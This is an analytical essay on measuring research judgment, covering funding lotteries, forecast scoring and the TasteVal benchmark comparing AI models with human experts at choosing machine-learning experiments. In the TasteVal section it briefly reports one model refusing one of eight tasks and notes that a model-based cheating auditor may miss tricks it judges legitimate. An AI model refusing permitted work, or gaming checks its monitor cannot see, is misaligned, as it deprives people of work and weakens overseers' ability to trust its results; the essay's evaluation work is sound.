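A funding lottery can measure the effect of money directly. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began using one in 2013, in which reviewers drew up a shortlist and the council picked winners from it at random. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) followed 88 of the shortlisted researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers and received 1.06 times as many citations. The 95% interval for publications runs from 0.67 to 1.39, so the result is consistent with both no effect and an increase of a third.

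Testing how well a panel predicts success requires a lottery that also funds some projects the panel would have passed over. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany came close to this in 2017 with its Experiment! program, which DORA (2025) describes as a small scheme for high-risk ideas in engineering and the life and natural sciences. Of 594 applications, 119 made the shortlist. The jury approved 17 directly, and 85 went into a lottery drum, which according to the foundation held every eligible application, including those the jury had already selected.

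This design allows a comparison between the jury's favorites and a random sample of everything the jury considered good enough to fund, but one round is probably too small to detect a difference. The jury's 17 picks were 20% of the drum. If its preferences correlated at 0.26 with outcomes in this pool, its picks would do about 0.36 standard deviations better than the average application in the drum. With 17 projects in each group, the margin of error is 0.67 standard deviations. An 80% chance of detecting the jury's advantage would require about 118 projects per group, or seven such rounds.

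Most of the recent results concern who applies, who wins and what the process costs. *Lottery before peer review* (2025) covers a scheme that draws lots first and sends only the winners to reviewers. Funded projects from female applicants rose by 23% compared with the earlier procedure, and estimated costs were 68% lower than for conventional review. The British Academy began awarding its small research grants by partial lottery in 2022, and the independent academics Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke are working with it on the results.

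Interim figures in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* show that under the British Academy's lottery, non-white scholars' share of applications rose from 25% to 35% and their share of awards rose from 19% to 34%. These figures suggest that their chance of winning a grant also rose relative to white applicants', from about 70% as likely to about 96%. Without results from the projects, it is unclear whether the assessors had been biased or had been responding to differences between the proposals.

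Austria's 1000 Ideas program gives grants of €50,000 to €175,000 for risky projects, chosen by anonymous review followed by a partial lottery. Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research* that citation outcomes varied significantly more among these projects than among the Austrian Science Fund's conventional grants. About a quarter of recipients said their projects had not met their original objectives. The program also asks for speculative ideas and tells applicants that failure is acceptable, so the greater variation in citations can't be attributed to the lottery alone.

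### Do panels mark down new ideas?

Boudreau and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. Because the assignment was random, the lower scores for novelty can't be due to novel proposals going to stricter reviewers.

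The reviewers may have been right to give novel proposals lower scores. Novel projects fail more often, and researchers working in a new area may leave more gaps in their plans. Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, but applicants chose how novel their proposals were, so the novel ones could have been weaker in other ways. Scores alone can't show whether the reviewers were biased or judged the proposals well.

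Li and Agha's results give some support to the panels, because better scores predicted papers in the top 0.1% more strongly than they predicted citations in general. That would be surprising if panels rewarded only safe work. But the data cover only funded grants. If panels rejected the most unusual proposals, they could still look good at recognizing breakthroughs, because those proposals would be missing.

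In Vingre's evaluation, by contrast, the Austrian lottery weakened the link between applicants' past citations and their chances of an award, compared with conventional funding. Measures of novelty and interdisciplinarity became more strongly associated with success. This suggests that fine ranking by experts favors established researchers and familiar work, at least in Austria.

**Whether a preference for safe projects is a mistake depends on how the funder measures success.** Suppose a conventional project has a 60% chance of producing 2 units of value and a novel one has a 20% chance of producing 10. The novel project is worth more on average, 2 units against 1.2. But if a lab runs both once, the conventional project does better 48% of the time, the novel one does better 20% of the time, and both fail the other 32%. A benchmark that labels the winner of each pair as the better choice would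 mostly reward choosing the conventional project, and a model with a high win rate on it might choose projects that produce less value overall. Scientific outcomes are heavily skewed like this. In Li and Agha's sample, the median grant had 116 citations and the mean was 291. This is another reason to report average results along with win rates.

The experts in a comparison have these tendencies too. If a panel undervalues novel proposals, a model could beat it just by scoring them higher, without being any better at telling good novel ideas from bad ones. A model trained on the panel's scores would learn to undervalue them too. Reporting results separately for conventional and novel proposals would reveal both problems.

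### Comparing a model with a panel

It is unfair to a grant panel to test whether a model's scores for the funder's past awards predict citations better than the panel's did. The test would be easy to run, and it also looks easy for a model to pass, since by Fang and colleagues' figures the model would only have to beat 54% on pairs of funded grants.

Suppose a model has exactly the same skill as the earlier panel, so that each one's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with outcomes. If the funder takes the panel's top 20%, the panel's correlation drops to 0.26 among those projects. The model's correlation drops less, because the funder did not select on the model's scores. How far the model's correlation drops depends on how closely the two sets of scores agree.

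| Correlation between the model's and the panel's scores, all applications | Model's correlation with outcomes, funded projects | Panel's correlation with outcomes, funded projects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

In the top row, a model no better than the panel looks almost twice as good. The panel has already used most of what it knew to choose these projects, so the remaining differences between them are mainly ones it couldn't foresee. Any information the model has that the panel lacked still helps predict those differences. The test also gives the panel no credit for what it rejected. In this example, the funded projects would do 0.7 standard deviations better than the average applicant's project, but a comparison within the funded group doesn't measure that difference.

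A model that wins such a test could still be useful as a second opinion. If a funder has 100 approved projects and money for 50, the table suggests the model would help choose among them. But the result isn't evidence that the model could replace the panel, because nobody has tested it on the applications the panel screens out. It might give a high score to a badly flawed proposal that any reviewer would reject.

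Correcting the panel's 0.26 back to 0.5 would help only as far as the assumptions behind the formula hold. The model's figure also needs a correction, which requires the model's scores on the rejected applications. A funder usually keeps those applications, so it can at least run the model on all of them and report how closely the model's scores match the panel's.

It is better to let each chooser select from all the proposals. The Volkswagen Foundation did this in 2024 to compare a conventional panel with a system in which applicants review one another's proposals. The foundation committed in advance to funding the proposals that either method selected, according to *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation*. A lab could run a similar comparison with an AI model in place of the applicant reviewers. The model and the panel would each choose 20 projects from the same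 100 applications, and the lab would fund both lists on equal terms, without telling the project teams which list they were on.

Adding a third list of 20, drawn at random from all 100 applications, would show whether the panel or the model does better than chance. The lab would then have to pay for some projects that both think are bad. If it can't afford this, it could draw the third list only from applications that pass a basic check for serious flaws, as the funding lotteries do. The results would then apply only to choices among sound proposals, and they would again not measure how well the panel catches unsound ones.

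## Recording forecasts before the results exist

Funding every project that a model or a panel of experts picks is expensive. A cheaper test is to have both forecast the results of experiments that a lab will run anyway, and to record their forecasts before the results exist. Nobody then has to judge a choice while knowing how it turned out, and the model can't have seen the results.

Such a test can show that a model predicts results better than experts do, but not that it would propose better experiments.

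### Running the test

The lab first lists the experiments it will run and states what will count as success in each. An entry comparing training methods A and B might read, "B scores at least one point higher than A on the mathematics exam, averaged over three runs of each." Because no outcomes exist yet, nobody can select experiments by how they turned out. The list may still be unrepresentative, since it contains only experiments that the lab's researchers thought of and considered worth the money.

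The success rule should be strict enough that nobody can argue about it later. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, researchers bet on 22 hypotheses about group innovation. A hypothesis counted as supported only if the result went in the predicted direction and the Bayes factor, which measures the strength of evidence, was at least 10.

The choice of threshold can decide whether a forecast succeeds. Kanke had six frontier models read seven recent papers on language processing and propose 415 small experiments, each with a threshold and a probability of passing it. Four of the proposals tested the same hypothesis about one paper, and reviewers read all four results as supporting it. Three passed with a threshold of a 5 percentage point difference, while the fourth failed because its threshold was 8 points. Also asking for a forecast of the size of the difference makes the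 test depend less on a single cutoff.

Next, the lab freezes the model and records the exact version, the prompt, the tools and the method for combining repeated answers. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), a retrospective benchmark, recommends timestamping the model weights, prompts, historical inputs and forecasts, and declaring the evaluation protocol in advance. Without this record, a lab could try ten prompts and report only the best one. Freezing a bad prompt will make the model look worse than it is, so the lab should first tune the prompt on older experiments.

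The model and the experts then read the same description of each experiment and give their probabilities separately. Sharing one description keeps either side from winning because it had better documents, but experts may still know about a failed attempt that the description omits. The lab can ask them to note such knowledge, and it should report the forecasts of whoever designed the experiment apart from the other forecasts.

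Both sides should also answer in the same format. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt found that people gave higher forecasts when the slider had a wider range. How forecasters are paid matters too. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) offered five randomly drawn experts $1,000 each, minus a penalty proportional to their squared error. They avoided a prize for the most accurate forecaster because it could have encouraged risk-taking. Someone who has to beat 200 others has a better chance of winning with a few extreme guesses than with honest ones.

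The lab then registers the forecasts with a date, ideally in a public registry. If the experiments are confidential, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. This prevents people from revising or dropping forecasts after seeing the results. A lab could still register five tests and publicize only the most flattering one, so outsiders need to see how many it registered.

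After that, the lab runs every experiment regardless of the forecasts, and the people or agents running them should not see the forecasts. In Kanke's study, a separate agent attempted all 415 experiments, including those the models had ranked last, and 412 produced a result. The lab can then score every forecast, which removes the problem of selective labels within the list. The lab needs a rule for crashed runs before it starts, because dropping them would favor optimistic forecasters. Luck still affects each result unless the lab repeats the runs.

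### Scoring probabilities

Suppose two forecasters predict the winners of ten comparisons between training methods. They make the same picks, and seven are correct. One is 70% confident in every pick and the other is 95% confident. They are equally accurate, but the first forecaster's probabilities are better because they match the share of picks that were correct.

| Confidence in every pick | Accuracy | Brier score | Log score |
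|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 95% | 70% | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| 50% (no opinion) | – | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Lower is better for both scores. The Brier score averages squared errors. The first forecaster's seven correct picks each have a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09 and the three wrong ones 0.7² = 0.49, for an average of 0.21. The second forecaster's squared errors are close to zero for correct picks but 0.90 for each wrong one. This overconfident forecaster scores worse than someone who always says 50%. A lab that skipped its check runs whenever this forecaster was 95% sure would be wrong three times in ten.

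If an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster states *q*, the expected Brier score is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. The second term is luck, which no forecaster can avoid. In the example, luck accounts for 0.21 of each score, and overconfidence adds 0.25², or about 0.06, to the second score.

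The log score is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is now the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It also rewards honesty, but it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. The penalty for a wrong forecast at 99% confidence is 4.6, more than six times the penalty for a forecast of 50%. Under the Brier score, it is about four times as large. A wrong forecast at 100% confidence makes the log score infinite, so a lab that uses it should limit forecasts to a range such as 1% to 99%. The Brier score is the safer main measure because models sometimes answer 0 or 100.

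Some questions involve more luck than others, so Brier scores are comparable only when everyone answers the same questions. In Kanke's study, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.120 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.222 when each forecast its own experiments. Astra had set stricter thresholds, and only 20% of its experiments passed, compared with 55% of Fable's. Always forecasting each model's pass rate would have scored 0.16 on Astra's experiments and 0.25 on Fable's. When both models forecast all the experiments from written descriptions, Astra scored 0.179 and Fable 0.192, so most of the apparent gap came from the difference in questions.

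### How many questions a test needs

The estimate of about 200 decision points for telling a win rate of 60% from 50% applies equally to a model's accuracy at predicting winners. In the formula behind it, 1.96 stands for the 5% significance level and 0.84 for the 80% chance of detecting the difference:

*n* = [(1.96·√(0.5·0.5) + 0.84·√(0.6·0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 194.

Comparing a model with an expert usually takes more. When both answer the same questions, only those where exactly one of them is right reveal a difference. Suppose the model alone is right on 30% of the questions and the expert alone on 20%. The model is then ten points more accurate, exactly one of them is right on half of the questions, and

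*n* = [(1.96·√0.5 + 0.84·√(0.5 − 0.1²)) / 0.1]² ≈ 390.

Detecting a lead takes fewer questions if the model and the expert usually agree. If only the model is right on 15% of the questions and only the expert is right on 5%, the same ten-point lead takes only about 155 questions to detect.

Many tests of research judgment have about 100 items or fewer. With 100 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 60% has only about an even chance of scoring significantly above 50%. When the model is compared with an expert, a test of this size has about a 29% chance of detecting a true ten-point lead of 30% against 20%. The lead would have to be about 20 points for that chance to reach 80%. "No significant difference" in such a test is therefore almost no evidence that the model and the experts are equally good.

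Significant results from small tests also tend to be exaggerated. A score has to reach 61 out of 100 to be significantly above chance. If the model's true accuracy is 55%, every significant result will overstate it by at least six points.

With 92 pairs, the test by Baig and colleagues could reliably distinguish an accuracy of about 64% or more from chance. Wen and colleagues' system scored 63.6% on 33 unpublished pairs, but a test of that size can reliably distinguish only an accuracy of about 74% or more from chance.

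These calculations assume that the questions are independent. If a lab draws ten questions from each project, one wrong belief about a project can lead to wrong answers on all ten. If the model's lead over the expert on one question has a correlation of 0.1 with its lead on another from the same project, the lab needs about 740 questions instead of 390. Kanke's 415 experiments came from only seven papers, so Kanke rightly calculated the margins of error across papers. A lab with a fixed budget usually learns more by asking a few questions about each of many projects than by asking many questions about a few projects.

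### How well people forecast experiments

DellaVigna and Pope had online workers alternately press two keys for ten minutes. They compared 18 ways of motivating the workers, such as different payments or a donation to charity, with about 550 workers in each group. After the experiment ended, they told 208 academics the results for three groups and asked them to forecast the other 15. The researchers did not look at the full results until the forecasts were in.

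The average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results. Its average error was 93 points, against 169 for a typical individual expert, and it was more accurate than 96% of the experts. Averaging the forecasts of five experts reduced the error to 114. A model with an error of 130 would be more accurate than the typical expert but less accurate than a group of five, so a test should report both comparisons.

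Experts with more citations, higher academic rank or publications on the topic were no more accurate than other experts. As a group, the experts had smaller errors than students and online workers, but they were no better at ranking the 15 treatments. The online workers' average forecast had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the results, compared with 0.83 for the experts' average. A lab deciding what to run first mostly needs the order, so the usual error measures can overstate how useful expertise would be.

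*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) later covered a much wider range of experiments. It analyzed 53,298 forecasts from the first 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers post planned studies and others forecast the results. The average forecast was again informative, but people overestimated the effects of the treatments. Expertise in a study's field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. DellaVigna and Vivalt show how to correct the overestimation by shrinking forecasts toward zero, and how to give more weight to forecasters with a good record.

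Replication projects offer another test, because researchers can bet on whether a published finding will hold up before anyone starts repeating the experiment. In a prediction market, they trade contracts that pay one token if the finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't, so the price serves as a forecast. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects with 103 findings. Market prices predicted the outcome correctly 73% of the time, and averages of the same people's survey answers did so 66% of the time. Both were too optimistic. The average price implied that 63% of the findings would replicate, but only 49% did.

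Such forecasts are easy to overrate without a simple rule for comparison. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, the market's opening prices were calculated from the original studies' p-values and classified 76% of the claims correctly. After trading, the figure was 69%. Judging by the reported significance levels, there were only about 30 claims, so the drop may be chance, but there is no sign that trading improved accuracy. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) likewise reports that behavioral scientists were no better than simple heuristics and often worse. If a test compares an AI model only with experts, the model could beat them without being better than a simple formula.

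Experts can also agree with one another and still be wrong. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 experts predicted which of two versions of a web page had won in a randomized comparison. They were right 48.5% of the time, and a majority vote got 24 of 50 right. Yet their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.53, about the same as among the researchers who labeled TASTE. Fifty comparisons are too few to rule out that the experts had some skill.

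### How well models forecast experiments

The first strong results for language models came from survey experiments. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond to the materials from 70 experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as good as human forecasters achieved. Accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies, which makes memorization an unlikely explanation. *Can large language models help predict results*, by Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), found correlations of 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts on one large study of emotions and gender.

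*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, the 2026 published version of Hewitt and colleagues' work, confirmed the strong correlation but found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effect sizes, as people do. GPT-4's correlations were lower on 15 very large studies that each tested many treatments, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

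These are fair comparisons with experts, and the models did well. But the outcome in each case was how ordinary people respond to a text or a question, and language models are trained on an enormous amount of writing that shows such responses. It doesn't follow that a model can predict what a new training method will do.

Three studies from October 2026 tested forecasts of machine learning experiments. In Kanke's, the models' forecasts of their own experiments had a Brier score of 0.192 (lower is better), against 0.240 for a baseline that used the average pass rate on the other papers. A fresh copy of the same model that read only the paper and the proposed experiments did about as well as the model that had designed them and searched the literature. The difference was 0.006, with a margin of error of 0.015. The average of six models' forecasts scored 0.179, so averaging seems to improve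 models' forecasts as it does people's.

The rankings were less impressive. A panel of model auditors later rated an agent's first choice the most valuable of its five experiments 38% of the time, against 20% for a random pick. But the agents mostly ranked experiments in the order they had written them, and always picking the first one written did about as well.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how 269 changes to working programs would affect the programs' scores on eight small machine learning tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the effect 82% of the time, and its predictions explained 49% of the variance in the results.

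The 82% looks less impressive given how Bansal and colleagues built the test. They had models propose changes, half intended to improve the score and half to worsen it. By their figures, predicting that every change would have its intended effect would have been right roughly 74% of the time. The forecasters were not told the intention, but an idea meant to fail may be easy to recognize, and a lab has no such ideas among its real options, since somebody thinks each of them will work.

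Bansal and colleagues also conclude that all five models underestimate the size of changes. I think their own numbers show the opposite. They regressed the predicted changes on the actual ones and got a slope of 0.61 for Opus 5.5. Even an ideal forecaster would have a slope below 1 on this measure, because part of every large change is unforeseeable. A lab needs to know how large the actual change tends to be when the model predicts a given one, which is the slope of the reverse regression. That slope is *R*² divided by theirs, or 0.49/0.61 = 0.80, so when Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 10 points, the average gain was about 8. The corresponding slopes for the other four models are between 0.62 and 0.72, so all five overestimated the size of changes, as the forecasters in social science did.

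In the third study, part of TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments that models and human experts had designed for four of their tasks. They asked various models to predict each experiment's score from the task, the experiment's description and the earlier results from the same run. To make errors comparable, they divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that run, and capped the result at 2.

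A rule that always predicted the run's latest score had an error of 0.608, and one that predicted its best score so far had an error of 0.561. From their repeated runs, Jaffe and Sherburn estimated that even a forecaster who knew every experiment's true average score would have an error of 0.211. They report that models have closed half of the gap between the first rule's error and 0.211, which puts the best error at about 0.41. Measured from the second rule's error, models have closed about 43%. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of the first gap by October 2030.

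The floor makes these numbers much easier to interpret than an error of 0.41 alone. It is probably too low, because it leaves out the variation from a coding agent implementing the same description in different ways. Models may therefore be closer to the lowest achievable error than they appear. Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so nobody knows how much of the unexplained half of the variance a better forecaster could have predicted.

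None of the three studies collected forecasts from human experts, so they can't show that models foresee machine learning results better than researchers do. Kanke has published all 415 experiments, so researchers who haven't seen the results could forecast them from the same descriptions the models used. One full set of expert forecasts would cost about $7,400, assuming each takes nine minutes, as answers did for Wen and colleagues' experts, at the $119 an hour used in TasteVal's cost estimates. With only seven papers, the comparison would detect only a large difference, but it would be the first direct one of its kind.

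### When results come late or never

Research results can take years. DellaVigna and Vivalt had results for only 66 of the 100 projects that researchers had posted on the prediction platform by 2024. Developers replace their models within months, so a lab that waits for a slow project will end up evaluating an obsolete model.

Small experiments avoid the delay. Kanke's experiments took a median of 12 minutes to implement, and each researcher's set of five cost about $15 on average, including the proposals. But a model that predicts small experiments well may predict a month-long training run poorly, and labs most need good forecasts for expensive runs.

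Another option is to keep the questions and results secret and test each new model on the questions. The experts' forecasts remain a usable baseline because they were made before the results existed. The new model's test is retrospective, so it works only as long as the results stay out of training data. Even then, a newer model may have read later papers, unavailable to the experts, showing that method B usually performs better.

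Scoring forecasts as the results come in can be misleading, because failures often come to light sooner than successes. Suppose 40 of 100 projects will eventually succeed, and after six months 30 have failed and five have succeeded. At that point, a pessimist who gave every project a 20% chance has a Brier score of 0.13 (lower is better), while a well-calibrated forecaster who said 40% has 0.19. Once all the results are in, the pessimist has 0.28 and the other forecaster 0.24. The lab should decide in advance when to score each group of projects, and treat any earlier scores as provisional.

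Forecasts can also change the results. If a team learns that the model gives its project a 10% chance of success, it may try less hard or give up at the first setback, and the forecast will look more accurate than it was. Keeping forecasts sealed until the end prevents this, but the lab can't use them in the meantime. It could instead reveal the forecasts for a random half of the projects. If projects with low forecasts fail more often in that half than in the other, the forecasts are probably influencing the work.

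The hardest case is when the lab uses the forecasts to decide which experiments to run, because it then never learns whether the forecasts for the ones it rejected were right. In a decision market, where prices determine which options someone pursues, this also distorts the forecasts. Traders can't earn anything on an option that nobody will test, so they have no reason to correct its price.

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, solved this by choosing some studies at random. Their 162 traders bet on whether 41 published experiments would replicate, knowing that the team would repeat the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random from the other 17. Every study could therefore be selected, but those in the middle group had only a 2 in 17 chance, so the team multiplied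 payoffs on those studies by 8.5 (17/2) to make betting on them equally worthwhile.

The market predicted replication fairly well. Of the 12 studies with the highest prices, 83% replicated, compared with 33% of the 12 with the lowest. Prices correlated with outcomes at 0.51, but this probably overstates how well traders could judge a typical study, because nearly all of the tested studies came from the two extremes of the price range. This is the opposite of the range restriction that makes grant panels look worse than they are.

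Picking two studies at random gave traders a reason to bet on every study, but two is far too few to estimate the middle group's replication rate. Neither replicated. If each represents 8.5 studies in that group, the estimated replication rate for all 41 studies is 34%. If one had replicated, the estimate would have been 55%.

A lab that lets a model choose experiments faces the same problem. Suppose the model picks 20 of 100 proposals each quarter, and the lab also runs four chosen at random from the other 80. After ten quarters, the lab will have results from 40 rejected proposals, enough to estimate their success rate to within about 15 percentage points.

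## Giving models and experts the same unsolved problem

Forecasting tests score predictions about experiments that someone else designed. A lab can find out who designs better experiments by giving a model and human experts the same unsolved problem, letting each choose what to run, and comparing the measured results. The lab tests both sides' ideas, and there is no published answer to leak.

TasteVal is a test of this kind. Jaffe and Sherburn know of no earlier benchmark that scored research choices by their real outcomes while separating those choices from the work of carrying them out.

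### How TasteVal works

The eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn haven't released these tasks, so that future models can't train on them, but they published another that they didn't use. In that task, the contestant gets about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of raw web text in nine languages and must choose the 500 million that will best train a small model. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu, yet every language counts equally in the score. The contestant has to decide how strictly to filter the text and how often to repeat the Zulu.

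Contestants describe experiments only in words. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. The agent isn't told whether a person or a model wrote the description. One monitor rejects descriptions so vague that the agent would have to make research decisions itself, and another blocks reports that contain suggestions for what to try next.

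Each attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours of elapsed time. Contestants see their scores on validation data, but the final result comes from test data they never see. Twenty models made six attempts at each task. The 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, made one attempt each.

### Turning scores into computing time

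The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is how many times as much compute as the model the best expert attempt needed to reach the same score. If the expert reached its final score after 40 GPU-hours and the model reached that score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model finishes with a lower score than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score. A model that needs all 40 GPU-hours to reach the score the expert had after 10 gets a multiplier of 0.25.

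Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Fable 5.1 scored 1.72 and GPT-6 Astra 1.60, but both intervals include 1, so these two models may be no more efficient than the experts.

The 2.3 figure is partly indirect because, once a model passes the expert's best score, a direct comparison measures only how quickly it reached that score, not how far it exceeded it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared the newest models with Opus 5.0, then converted the result into expert units using models they could compare with both Opus 5.0 and the experts. This conversion assumes that the ratio between Opus 5.0 and the experts is the same at every score level. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring everyone on the other seven barely changed its multiplier.

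The lead is much smaller in final scores. On a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert attempt scores 1, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14, with an interval from 1.01 to 1.31. This is consistent with a multiplier of 2.3 because progress slows late in an attempt. If an expert reaches 90% of their final score after 20 hours of a 40-hour attempt, a model that scores 11% higher throughout will match the expert's final score in half the time.

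The two measures also give very different rates of progress. The compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since. Final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. Between GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold and the final score rose by a factor of 1.6.

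Some of the acceleration could come from the experts' progress slowing over time. Suppose an expert reaches 70% of the final score after 5 hours, 85% after 10 and 100% after 40. If three successive models finish at 70%, 85% and 100%, each improves on the last by 15 points, but their multipliers are 0.125, 0.25 and 1, so the multiplier first doubles and then quadruples. The multiplier is still the better measure for a lab that wants to know how much computing it would save, but its doubling every three months doesn't necessarily mean that the models' results are getting twice as good in that time.

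### Does efficiency on these tasks show judgment?

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, objects that TasteVal measures how well contestants improve the metric each task gives them. A contestant who does this well may still be poor at deciding which metrics matter.

The best reply is that choosing experiments well is the main way to improve the metric in TasteVal. Models can't win by writing better code, because models and experts use the same coding agent, and brute force doesn't help much when they all have the same 40 hours. Improving a known metric within a fixed budget is also a large part of what AI developers do.

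Cheating doesn't seem to explain the result either. An auditor built on Opus 5.5 found no rule-breaking in the leading models' official submissions. But people checked only the submissions it flagged, so the audit may have missed tricks that Opus 5.5 classifies as legitimate.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the models depend on the metric by withholding it on four tasks. Contestants got a description of the goal but no validation data, scores or scoring function. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled its prediction of the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a set-aside part of the training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly.

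With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts also still had the metric, so 0.54 understates how Opus 5.0 would compare with experts who lacked it. If losing the metric also halved the experts' efficiency, Opus 5.0 would again be about level with them. But experienced researchers may be better at working out what to measure, in which case the models would still trail them. Giving three experts each of the four altered tasks would be the most direct test of Hadfield-Menell's objection, and would cost about $110,000 at TasteVal's rates.

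The models' solutions were not very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 label 540 of them by their relation to the published literature. Some tuned a known recipe, some combined known components and some changed a component, but none contained an invented component. Nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts.

This doesn't distinguish the models from the experts, though, because none of the experts invented anything. Of their solutions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% changed a known component. If experts invented something in one attempt out of ten on average, 24 attempts would produce no inventions about 8% of the time. The tasks may reward skillful recombination, or 40 GPU-hours may be too little to develop a new method. Either way, TasteVal can't show who would do better on a problem that known methods don't solve.

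The experts did seem better at judging evidence. The strongest ones began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was luck. Skipping these checks does little harm in TasteVal, where Jaffe and Sherburn designed the scoring to have little noise and usually take under ten minutes. It could do a lot of harm in a project where each result takes a month and the next decision depends on it.

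Models also do better when they think for longer, and TasteVal doesn't count that thinking against the computing budget. Opus 5.0's multiplier was 0.58 at low reasoning effort and 1.29 at the maximum. A lab short of chips but not of money would pay for the extra thinking. But Opus 5.0 can look better or worse than the experts depending on how long it thinks, so each multiplier applies only to a model at a particular setting.

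Jaffe and Sherburn say that TasteVal leaves out problem choice and that most of the progress so far has been shallow and moderate optimization. They have shown that Opus 5.5 probably chooses experiments more efficiently than strong experts when the problem and the measure of success are given. Choosing experiments efficiently is the part of research judgment that saves computing.

### The best of three experts and the best of twenty models

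TasteVal's baseline is the best of about three expert attempts per task. If expert results follow a normal distribution, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

How much computing that saves depends on how much the experts differ. If an expert one standard deviation above average needs half as much computing as an average one, the baseline is about 1.8 times as efficient as a typical expert, and Opus 5.5 is about four times as efficient. Jaffe and Sherburn found that human performance varied widely, so the gap could be about this large.

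Part of the 0.85 is luck, just as luck helped the best performers in Wen and colleagues' study. The baseline combines the winning attempts of eight different people, and nobody could have picked them all in advance, so it doesn't represent an outstanding researcher whom a lab could hire. To compare a model with such a researcher, a lab would have to choose the person by their results on earlier tasks and then test both on new ones.

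The comparison averages the models' six attempts but counts only the experts' best attempt. It would be fairer to compare the average expert with the average model attempt, or the best of three from each group. Publishing all 24 expert results would let readers make either comparison.

Naming the best of 20 models creates the opposite error. Suppose all 20 were exactly as efficient as the expert baseline, so that every true multiplier was 1, and each estimate had an independent error as large as Opus 5.5's interval implies. The highest of the 20 estimates would then average about 1.9.

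The real effect is smaller, because most of the 20 models are clearly weaker and only about four were in contention for first place. The best of four equally good models would score about 1.4. The models also share much of the error, since a set of tasks that happens to suit one tends to suit the others, and shared error doesn't affect which model ranks first. Testing Opus 5.5 on new tasks would remove the effect.

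The interval is also probably too narrow, which is a more serious problem. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated it by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the attempts within them, and most of the uncertainty comes from differences between tasks. With only seven or eight tasks, this method tends to understate the margin of error. A corrected interval might be a quarter to a third wider on a logarithmic scale, which would move its lower end from 1.15 to slightly below 1. The evidence that Opus 5.5 beats the best of three experts is therefore borderline, though there is considerably stronger evidence that it beats a typical expert.

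The conditions also differed for people and models in ways that a score doesn't show.

| | Expert attempts | Opus 5.5 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | $9,123 | $282 |
| Experiments proposed | 49 | 24 |
| Proposals rejected by the monitor | 5.6 | 0.5 |

TasteVal's experts worked for a median of 67 hours, while a typical model attempt took 48 hours from start to finish. The experts also had 4 to 16 paid hours beforehand to review the relevant literature, though they knew only roughly what the problem would be. They put in far more effort than Wen and colleagues' experts, which makes TasteVal's human baseline one of the better ones.

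Unfamiliarity with the setup probably held the experts back somewhat. Three-quarters of their rejected proposals were too vague, and rejections were 69% less common in the last ten GPU-hours than in the first ten, so the experts were still learning to write for the coding agent. Rejected proposals used no GPU time, but they took up the experts' time and attention, so a practice task would have helped.

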